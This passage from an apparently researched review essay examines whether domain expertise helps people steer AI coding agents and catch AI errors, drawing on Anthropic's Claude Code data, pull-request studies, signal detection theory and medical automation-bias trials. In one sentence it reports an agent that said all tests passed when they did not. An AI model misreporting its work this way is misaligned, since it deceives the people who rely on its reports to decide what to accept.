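The gap between occupations was also small in sessions that produced code. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of these sessions, compared with 29% for everyone else, and at least partial success in 89%, compared with 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because directing an agent resembles managing people. Anthropic notes that managers may also be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for, which would raise their verified rate.

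The five-point gap stayed about the same over the seven months while both groups improved. These results don't show that a typical lawyer could do a software engineer's job with Claude Code, because the lawyers in the data had chosen to use a programming agent, and many were probably writing small scripts for legal work they understood well. Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

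### One transcript, two ratings

The study's most serious weakness is that the expertise rating and the success rating come from the same transcript. Suppose expertise has no effect, and 125 of 500 novices and 125 of 500 experts succeed. The rater classifies most people correctly, but mistakes one in five successful novices for experts, because their sessions went smoothly, and one in five unsuccessful experts for novices.

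| | Sessions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated novice | 550 | 100 | 18% |
| Rated expert | 450 | 150 | 33% |

These invented numbers are close to Anthropic's 15% and 28–33%. A modest bias in the rater would be enough to produce a gap of that size, though this doesn't show that Anthropic's result isn't real.

One of the signals Claude used to rate expertise is also tied directly to verified success. A user who writes "run the full test suite before you commit" looks more expert, and if the tests pass, the session gains hard evidence of success that it would otherwise have lacked. This can't fully explain the link between expertise and success, because partial success also rises with expertise and doesn't require hard evidence. Corrections weaken the link, because they make a user look more expert but also count as evidence that the session went badly. Rating expertise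 from the first prompt alone, before anything had gone right or wrong, would remove much of the problem.

Anthropic's controls deal with a different objection, that experts choose different tasks. The controls sort tasks into bands by value and match users by whether they had a software occupation. But the values are a model's rough estimates of what a freelancer would charge, so two tasks in the same band can differ a good deal in difficulty. The controls also don't account for patience, general ability, practice with agents, or whether the project already had good tests.

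Anthropic says its appendix shows that the ratings move in the expected direction with independent records of activity and agree with a strong reference model on most sessions. For example, over 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes to code. This is good evidence that the model can identify the kind of work done, but weaker evidence that it can estimate how much the user knew, because the activity records don't test knowledge and the same smooth transcript could mislead both models.

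Nobody saw what happened after the sessions ended. A commit counts as a hard sign of success even if someone deletes the code a week later, and it may contain faults that no test covers. Baumann and colleagues ran automated security scans on their sessions and found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for those written entirely by people. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers, reports that successive generations of AI coding tools raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, points out that people use agents for nice-to-have jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A successful session may therefore be worth little to the person who ran it.

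Anthropic excluded sessions in which a program rather than a person ran Claude Code, and sessions run through other companies' code editors. It describes these as a substantial share of activity. If an expert works out a reliable instruction and then runs it automatically every night, the data would include the early experiments but none of the later successes. This could make experts look less successful than they are, though no one knows how often this happens.

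Anthropic also sells Claude Code and holds the transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same data. The conclusion that professionals' existing knowledge improves their results with the product is convenient for a company that sells to them. But the study also reports some less flattering results. For example, even experts reached verified success in at most about a third of sessions.

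Finally, everyone in the study used Claude, so it can show that experts finish with better results but not that they gain more from using AI. Experts can do better without gaining more. For example, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI tools made experienced developers slower.

### Measuring experience separately

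Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, measured skill and results separately rather than judging both from the same transcript. They gave 100 university-level students separate tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning. The students then directed an agent to build small web applications, without seeing or editing the code, and a human grader scored the results.

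Students who knew more computer science built better applications, with a correlation of 0.39, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for general reasoning. Writing skill also correlated with application quality, at 0.29. The knowledge scores came from separate tests, so a session that went well could not have raised them. This makes it more likely that at least part of the expertise gap Anthropic found is real.

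The result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's suggestion that a coding background is becoming less relevant. Knowledge of computer science helped these students even though they couldn't work on the code directly. But a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores, and the students built applications to match samples they had seen. An accountant or lawyer building a tool for their own profession would also need to know what it should do, and their expertise would give them an advantage there.

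Studies of real software projects can use the judgement of their maintainers. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which maintainers can discuss, accept or refuse. In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with agents. They split the people into halves by commits per year of account age.

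The less experienced half had a 31% lower acceptance rate. Their pull requests changed 1.47 times as many files, received 4.5 times as many review comments and took over five times as long to resolve. In one pull request, the developer repeatedly adjusted time limits to get the code through the project's automated checks, probably because they couldn't reproduce the project's test environment on their own computer. In another, the agent had written the feature, but the developer had trouble fitting it to the project's privacy rules. Both problems came from not knowing the particular project, much like the missing five-day window.

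*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study measured experience by each developer's share of the pull requests written and reviewed in a project, and compared "core" developers with "peripheral" ones. Across 9,427 pull requests made with agents, projects accepted 72.8% of those from core developers and 72.3% of those from peripheral ones.

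However, in about 93% of the accepted cases, the person who had given the agent the task also merged the result, so acceptance was rarely an independent judgment. Peripheral developers accepted 19.1% of the agents' changes without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. In one case the agent reported that all the tests passed when they did not, and after several more attempts the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing. The study excluded anyone who hadn't opened a pull request before 2025, so its peripheral developers were not beginners.

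The same problem could affect the 31% difference in acceptance if more experienced developers approve their own changes more often. Commits per year also measure activity rather than knowledge, so a veteran who works on private code would look inexperienced on GitHub.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used data from Cursor to study a wider group of 86,665 developers. An additional 6.6 years of work experience went with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* More experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code. But less experienced developers accepted more suggestions from autocomplete, an older tool that proposes the next few lines as a person types. One explanation is that an agent needs a clear description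 of the whole job, which experienced developers are better at giving.

This agrees with Anthropic's finding, but the difference is small, and accepted code isn't necessarily good code. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but they may have asked for simpler things or checked less carefully. Either could also explain the effect of experience. The research is also not wholly independent of the companies that sell agents. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a later study that Cursor carried out in partnership with Sarkar.

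Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user in the public SWE-chat sessions was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the agent in detail. Even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, 36.7% of users behaved this way. This shows that close steering is common, but the label describes users' behaviour, and there is no separate test of what they knew.

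The dataset also undercounts novices who give up, because a session never reaches the public record if the user discards everything the agent produced. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero, the true average would be about 59.

The survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) casts some doubt on Anthropic's abandonment gap. It asked people with different levels of experience about vibe coding, including how often they gave up when the AI's code became too messy or buggy, and found no significant differences between the groups. But people may not remember their failures accurately, and the survey grouped them by general experience rather than by knowledge of the task they had abandoned.

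An experienced developer can be a novice at the next task. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) controlled agents with plans and close supervision, but one warned that when an agent's solution fails in an unfamiliar area, it can take a long time to fix. Anthropic's data averaged fewer than two sessions per person, so its comparisons are mostly between different people. A stronger test of subject knowledge would compare how the same people direct the same agent on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, because their patience, general ability and skill with the tool would stay much the same.

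## Catching errors in what the AI produces

A person who steers an agent has to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and the output's appearance rarely helps. Before language models, someone who had numbered the tables, formatted the references and written clear sentences had probably taken care over the figures too, so readers could treat polish as a rough sign of care. A language model produces the same polish whether or not the content is right. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that most publicly available chatbots answer confidently and eloquently by default, even when they are making things up.

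Some errors are still obvious without subject expertise. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case, feedback on a question about owners of dogs and cats was about birds and fish, which any student who had read the question would notice. Other feedback treated two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, as equally suitable. It left out that Spearman's also works for ranked data, such as ratings from "poor" to "excellent", which a student would notice only if they already knew it.

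People's accounts of AI errors are biased towards the obvious ones, because people can only describe the errors they notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of participants who had encountered hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a model) named poor content quality as the main way to recognise them. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

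### What a checker can use

Someone who can't judge the output by its appearance needs something to compare it with. The accountant checking the reconciliation script has at least four options.

| What the checker uses | Example | Does it take subject knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | The March rent left the bank in March, so a match with February's entry is wrong | Yes, unless the checker knows which fact to look up |
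| A sense of plausible size | Bank payments don't take sixty days to clear | Usually |
| Knowledge of typical failures | Software confuses 4 March with 3 April; language models invent references | Partly, since anyone can learn the failures common to all AI output |
| An independent test | Running the script on a month that somebody has already reconciled by hand | Little to run the test, more to choose one that would expose the error |

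A novice's best hope of catching an error seems to be a test that doesn't share the AI's assumptions. The agent in the earlier example used the same mistaken sixty-day window in its script and its test, so the test passed even though the script was wrong. In a few subjects a program can supply an independent test, as proof checkers do in mathematics. In most others, a novice who doubts an answer will search the web.

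An older result suggests that searching the web may not help non-experts much. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

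The question writers aimed for questions that a search would not settle, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for everyday questions. The non-experts also had to find an answer rather than judge one. Judging may be easier, because a worked answer contains terms to look up, but it may also be harder, because a reader persuaded by a wrong answer has a reason to stop looking.

### Hits and false alarms

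A checker's hit rate is the share of wrong answers that they notice are wrong. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of correct answers that they wrongly reject, because a person who rejected everything would have a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

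d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The theory assumes that a checker feels some degree of suspicion about every answer and rejects an answer when that suspicion exceeds a certain threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A checker with a d′ of 0 rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

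In an invented case, an AI gives 100 answers. The expert has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, while the novice's rates are 30% and 20%. The table compares an AI that gets 20 answers wrong with one that gets 2 wrong. The fractions are averages over many batches of 100.

| | Expert, 20 wrong | Novice, 20 wrong | Expert, 2 wrong | Novice, 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 14 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
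| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 14 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Correct answers rejected | 8 | 16 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| All answers accepted | 78 | 78 | 88.8 | 79.8 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 17.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The expert's d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8, and the novice's is −0.52 − (−0.84), or about 0.3. If 20 of the 100 answers are wrong, the expert and the novice each accept 78 answers, so a study that recorded only how often people accept the AI's work would find no difference between them. However, the novice accepts 14 of the wrong answers, compared with 6 for the expert.

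Telling the novice to be more suspicious would lower the threshold for rejecting an answer, but the two curves would overlap as much as before. With a d′ of 0.3, a novice who caught 70% of the errors would also reject nearly 60% of the correct answers.

When the AI is usually right, false alarms outnumber the errors caught. If 2 answers in 100 are wrong, the expert rejects seven correct answers for every error caught, and the novice rejects about 33. Checking may still be worthwhile if a false alarm only leads to a second look and a missed error means a wrong drug dose. But if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the expert makes 10.4 mistakes by checking and would make only 2 by accepting everything. Even when 20 answers in 100 are wrong, checking raises the novice's mistakes from 20 to 30.

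The example keeps the hit rates fixed as the AI improves, which may overstate how many errors people would catch. The errors that remain in a better model's output may be the hardest to see, and someone who hasn't found a mistake for weeks may stop looking.

People can also easily confuse the share of wrong answers that a person accepts with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the novice with 20 wrong answers, the first is 70% and the second is 17.9%. *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), which compared how physics students and experts judged the same ChatGPT answers, reports a "false-positive rate" of 57% and describes it as over half of all the answers. That seems inconsistent with its finding that students accepted only 47% of the answers. The 57% may be the share of accepted answers that experts considered wrong, but readers can't be sure.

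### The same errors, different readers

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured both rates at four levels of knowledge in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*. They gave eight people the same 200 written reports on scans. Half of the reports contained a total of 120 errors, and the other half contained none. Radiologists had made the errors in their routine work, so the study tested how well people catch human mistakes rather than AI ones. The researchers left out errors that a reader could confirm only by looking at the scan again, so the readers had to judge from the text, as a person does when checking a chatbot's answer.

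| Readers (two of each) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% | 3.3 |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% | 3.0 |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 17% | 0.6 |

Zhou and colleagues give the rates but not d′, and the d′ values here assume that the false alarm rates refer to the 100 reports without errors. Calculating d′ also requires a small correction, because z(0%) is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which applies d′ to telling AI from humans, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by.

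The people without medical training missed more errors and objected to more correct reports than the radiologists did. Too much trust alone would not explain the false alarms. They were particularly poor at noticing omissions, catching 20% of them, while the radiologists caught 72–75%. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what the report should have included.

Senior radiologists did no better overall than junior ones, just as success in Claude Code stopped rising above the intermediate level. But each group had only two readers, so one person could change its result considerably. One of the non-physicians caught 46% of the errors and the other 30%. The language model DeepSeek-R1 caught 83% with a false alarm rate of 3%, so a reader without medical training would have done better with a second opinion from the model.

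Two studies measured both how often readers caught errors in AI output and how often they raised false alarms, but each tested only one kind of reader. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics questions, two correct and two wrong. The students rejected 92.1% of the wrong solutions and 21.1% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, for a d′ of about 1.1.

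Hit rates are only comparable when everyone checks the same material, because they depend heavily on how visible the errors are. The physics questions came from standard tests of introductory concepts, and each had one right answer. A rating of a teaching video is a matter of degree, and the experts' hit rate rose from 29% when the planted rating was two points off to 55% when it was four points off. These results therefore don't show that students are better checkers than experts.

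In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) had 20 future physics teachers in another class try to work out the electric field of a charged rod, then ask ChatGPT or Gemini. Eight had solved the problem at least partly and twelve had not. Every AI solution was correct, so the only possible mistake was to see an error where there was none. After one reading, nobody accepted the AI's solution outright. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something, and the other four, two from each group, did not accept it.

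They made similar decisions for different reasons. Those who had solved the problem checked signs, units and the logic of the procedure. The others got lost in the integrals, and one explained that they could not accept steps they did not understand. The first group could settle their doubts by checking, while the second could only ask for further explanation, which they might not be able to check either. Knowledge could also cause unfounded doubt, as when one student who had made progress on the problem held back because the AI used vectors, which was not the method taught in class.

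These students had been asked to think about what makes a solution valid before they saw any AI output. People learning in the ordinary way seem to check much less. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics that was programmed to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners had an online textbook, a search engine, a button for reporting problems and a small cash bonus for using the button. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

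The errors harmed results more for learners who knew less about statistics beforehand. Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This saves time if their beliefs are sound, but a novice may have no belief for the answer to conflict with. However, the account from Stevens doesn't list prior knowledge as a predictor of reporting. Learners who knew more may have solved the problems their own way without reporting the errors, in which case the 15% understates how many errors they noticed.

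### A dataset without the answer

Catching a false statement in a chatbot's reply is simpler than catching a flaw in a whole piece of work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-science task with the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The group included five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to do the task, which came from a real hiring test that applicants had several days to complete without AI.

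Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The dataset recorded things like weekly hours of meetings and email but, as the instructions pointed out, had no column showing who had left. That column would have been the "label", the thing a model learns to predict. Participants had to invent a substitute and be clear about how little they could conclude from a model trained on it.

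Left to itself, the agent made an error called label leakage. Suppose it labels everyone with more than ten hours of email a week as having left, then trains a model to predict who left, with hours of email among the inputs. The model can get nearly everyone right by recovering the ten-hour rule, without learning anything about who really leaves. When Ma and colleagues tried the task with a single prompt, the resulting models had reported accuracy of around 90% or more. That looks like success to a novice, but someone who knows how hard it is to predict resignations should be suspicious.

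The researchers measured expertise by asking participants about their experience, practice and confidence in seven data-science skills. Based on the answers, they classed eight participants as experts (the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer) and twelve as novices. Graders scored each notebook, a document that combines code, results and text, on whether it was complete and whether the analysis was valid. They also scored how well participants understood what they had built.

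| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Fully working analysis with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain the inputs to their model | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Submitted models that had label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average than the experts', because the experts spent more of the half-hour exploring the data and questioning the agent's choices.

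Two experts, both data scientists, recognised the circularity problem in their own work, and no novice did. Neither of these two submitted a leaking model. Eleven other people did, four of them experts, and none noticed the leak. Knowledge seems to have helped two people avoid the error while building the model, but it didn't help anyone find the error in a finished notebook.

Expertise did not guarantee understanding either. Three of the eight experts scored zero, while at least one scored 100%. One data scientist, who said "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," handed the work to three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reading the result. No novice scored above 60%. Three experts and five novices could not say whether the dataset contained the label, although the answer was in the instructions.

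With 20 people, most of these differences could be due to luck. Ma and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating" and describe the link between expertise and validity as weak. They report no significance tests for the gaps between experts and novices. The largest gap was in understanding, and a standard test on the published averages gives it a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in eight if expertise made no difference. The evidence is clearer that people who kept more of the decisions understood the result better and finished less of it. Both relationships were statistically significant, though a longer deadline might have weakened the one with how much people finished.

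The novices did try to check. One designer asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements, and a software engineer had agents criticise each other's work. Both notebooks were 100% complete, but both people missed the leakage. Checking a notebook against a list of requirements can confirm that it reports an accuracy figure, but not that the figure is meaningful. Another designer kept reading but admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". A language model that helped the researchers grade the notebooks also sometimes overlooked the leakage.

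In a second part of the session, participants edited a plan and criticised a notebook without AI. Both were about how employees use Copilot, and the researchers had planted eight flaws in them.

| Planted flaw | Noticed by, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Dropping employees who never used Copilot, which makes an adoption rate impossible to calculate | 14 |
| Using only one measure of adoption | 12 |
| Comparing only departments, not levels of seniority | 12 |
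| Showing stakeholders a bar chart of correlations | 8 |
| Treating a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 |
| A chart whose scale makes tiny differences look large | 3 |
| Code that doesn't do what the text beside it describes | 0 |
| Never stating that the analysis found no relationship | 0 |

The first five flaws were visible in what the plan or notebook proposed. To find the last three, people had to compare the text with the code, the chart or the numbers. For example, the correlations were about −0.005, but the interpretation discussed only what a high or a negative correlation would mean. Ma and colleagues don't break these counts down by expertise, though a count of zero means all eight experts missed the flaw too. They also didn't count how often people objected to something sound, so nobody can calculate d′ from these results.

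### Scientists reading about their own papers

If knowledge of the subject is enough, scientists should be the best people to check an AI's answers about their own papers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied this at NASA's Langley Research Center with ten scientists who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. A system searched the papers for relevant passages and passed them to a language model, which wrote the answers. The scientists said their reactions aloud as they first read the answers, then reviewed them again using a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors.

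Without the checklist, all ten spotted places where the model had misunderstood a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. An outsider would have missed many of these errors. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the model described a device that works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are all real optical processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction. When asked how such optics are made, the model listed their properties and uses. "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made," one scientist said.

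Novices find it especially hard to spot an answer that is true but beside the point, because looking up each statement will only confirm it. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that students could judge ChatGPT's answers as far as their knowledge allowed, but those who knew less struggled to tell a complete answer from an error-free one that missed the key aspect of the problem.

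In an earlier stage of the NASA study, domain experts and a language model developer reviewed the same answers. One answer about testing an array of microphones was accurate but left out the main test. The developer noted that it lacked detail and crucial information, but only the expert could have corrected it, because the expert could name the missing test and explain that most of the lessons for improving the array had come from it.

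The scientists were worse at catching false references, which takes no scientific knowledge. The model often invented authors, journals, page numbers and other parts of references, but only one of the ten scientists deliberately checked them. Another noticed a false reference because it had the scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, at least five found faulty references (five are named in the text, but a table gives eight). Some of the improvement may have come from rereading the answers, and the scientists found the checklist tiring. The study used a small open model that could run on NASA's own computers, and current models probably make fewer such errors. But the scientists missed the false references because they did not think to check them, and a better model would not change that.

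Experience with AI may teach people to check its output. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. These ratings are self-reported, and the checking may have come first, since students who check more will also find more invented citations.

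Anyone can check that a case cited by an AI tool exists, but it takes some legal training to read the case and see whether it supports the tool's answer. A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that doesn't support that answer.

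## When experts trust the AI too much or too little

A busy lawyer may not open a case that an AI tool cites, even if she has the expertise to see that it doesn't support the tool's answer. To catch an error, an expert has to know the subject, suspect that something is wrong, and take the time to check.

Experts can over-rely on an AI by accepting a wrong output, or under-rely on it by rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Suppose the accountant's reconciliation script has run without trouble for eleven months. If the accountant signs off the twelfth month's report without reading the line about the sixty-day window, that is over-reliance. If the script correctly warns that the firm paid a supplier twice, and the accountant dismisses the warning because they remember entering the payment only once, that is under-reliance.

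In signal detection terms, trust determines how suspicious an answer must look before a person rejects it. An expert with a high d′, meaning they are good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, will still accept errors they could easily have recognised if they trust the AI too much. An expert who never reads the output has a d′ of 0 regardless of their knowledge, because they have no way to tell which answers are wrong.

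### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known measurement of over-reliance among experts comes from breast cancer screening and did not involve a language model. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, established the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

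| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Approximate overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted for 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still rated fewer than half of the images correctly.

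Someone who copied all 40 of the AI's suggestions would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower than that, and the very experienced group scored about one point higher. This is because all three groups also gave a wrong rating to about a fifth of the images for which the suggestion was right. In the same session, the same people relied on the AI too much for some images and too little for others.

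The system was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. If it had been wrong 3% of the time and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the gap between the least and most experienced groups would have been about 3 points instead of 10. Dratsch and colleagues also did not compare the results with readings of the same images without AI, so the figures show only how much a wrong suggestion hurts compared with a right one.

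Very experienced readers of medical scans seem to resist some kinds of wrong AI suggestion completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false alarm. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

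An expert can inspect the spot flagged by a false alarm and dismiss it, but has no particular place to check when the AI suggests that nothing is wrong. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical radiologist's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to use their knowledge of what a tumour looks like.

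### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

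The physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If this group scored 84.9% on those, it scored about 62% on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

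The course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show this because everyone had taken it.

Seeing the model's reasoning may not help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* had physicians diagnose patients with rare blood diseases, then try again after seeing a language model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, so some may have sensed a problem but been unable to work out the right diagnosis.

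### What makes people stop checking

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to confirm independently. A deadline makes checking harder still, as with the data scientist who left the work to three subagents and ran out of time to read the result. But removing the deadline may not be enough to make people check. In experiments that secretly varied the accuracy of an AI's advice, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy eliminated people's tendency to follow the AI's wrong advice.

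A long run of correct outputs makes checking seem wasteful. Some relaxation is reasonable, since a tool that has been right 95 times in a row is probably good. But such a run is weaker evidence than it feels. A tool with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 95 independent tasks without a mistake, so an error rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. This calculation also assumes that somebody checked all 95 outputs. An expert who only glanced at them may have missed errors.

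Seeing an AI's answer before forming their own can discourage people from asking whether they know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 online participants. Participants could answer or decline to answer each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the AI model in the experiment almost always got wrong.

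Without access to AI and with no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. With access, they answered 9.2% correctly. In the experiment that measured confidence, their average rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. People also largely stopped admitting ignorance. In an experiment where the advice appeared automatically, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

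Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that, and someone who has found AI assistants right about most things has good reason to believe one about a turtle. The drop in correct answers is more troubling, because it means many people who would have answered correctly on their own gave a wrong answer instead. The participants were members of the public, not experts, but their results show that people can know the right answer and still not use it.

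Confidence in their own judgement can lead experts to trust the AI too little or too much. They may ignore a correct suggestion because it contradicts a diagnosis they are sure of, or miss a mistake because they are sure they would notice one and so read too quickly.

### Does an expert's eye work on machine-written text?

In the second case, the expert may be relying on a skill learned from human mistakes. rlsutter argues in *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output* that experts review work largely by matching it to patterns. A senior researcher who has read hundreds of drafts by junior colleagues knows what a draft looks like when its author has misunderstood a source. A language model makes different mistakes. It may invent a reference with a real-sounding journal and plausible authors, or write an argument that has the right structure but lacks a step the conclusion needs.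 The expert can end up approving such text because it seems as sound as competent human work.

According to the essay, practice alone doesn't correct this. An expert who reviews 500 AI-written reports without ever learning which ones contained errors becomes more confident but no more accurate.

Most of the NASA scientists missed the references the model had invented, but they noticed many places where it had misunderstood their papers. This suggests that much of an expert's judgement carries over to machine-written text. The scientists caught the misunderstandings by comparing the text with what they knew about the subject, which works whether a person or a model wrote it.

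rlsutter also cites the mammography experiment as evidence, since wrong suggestions affected radiologists at every level of experience. That is true, but they affected the most experienced least. The essay's claim that an expert with no habit of checking will approve more bad work than a novice who has to check everything is plausible, but it compares two habits as well as two levels of knowledge. A fair test would give experts and novices the same time to check matched sets of human and AI errors, and see whether the experts' advantage is smaller on the AI ones.

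### When the expert challenges the model

An expert who becomes suspicious of an answer will often ask the model to justify it. Randazzo and colleagues studied what happens next, as Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers by asking for clarification, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing.

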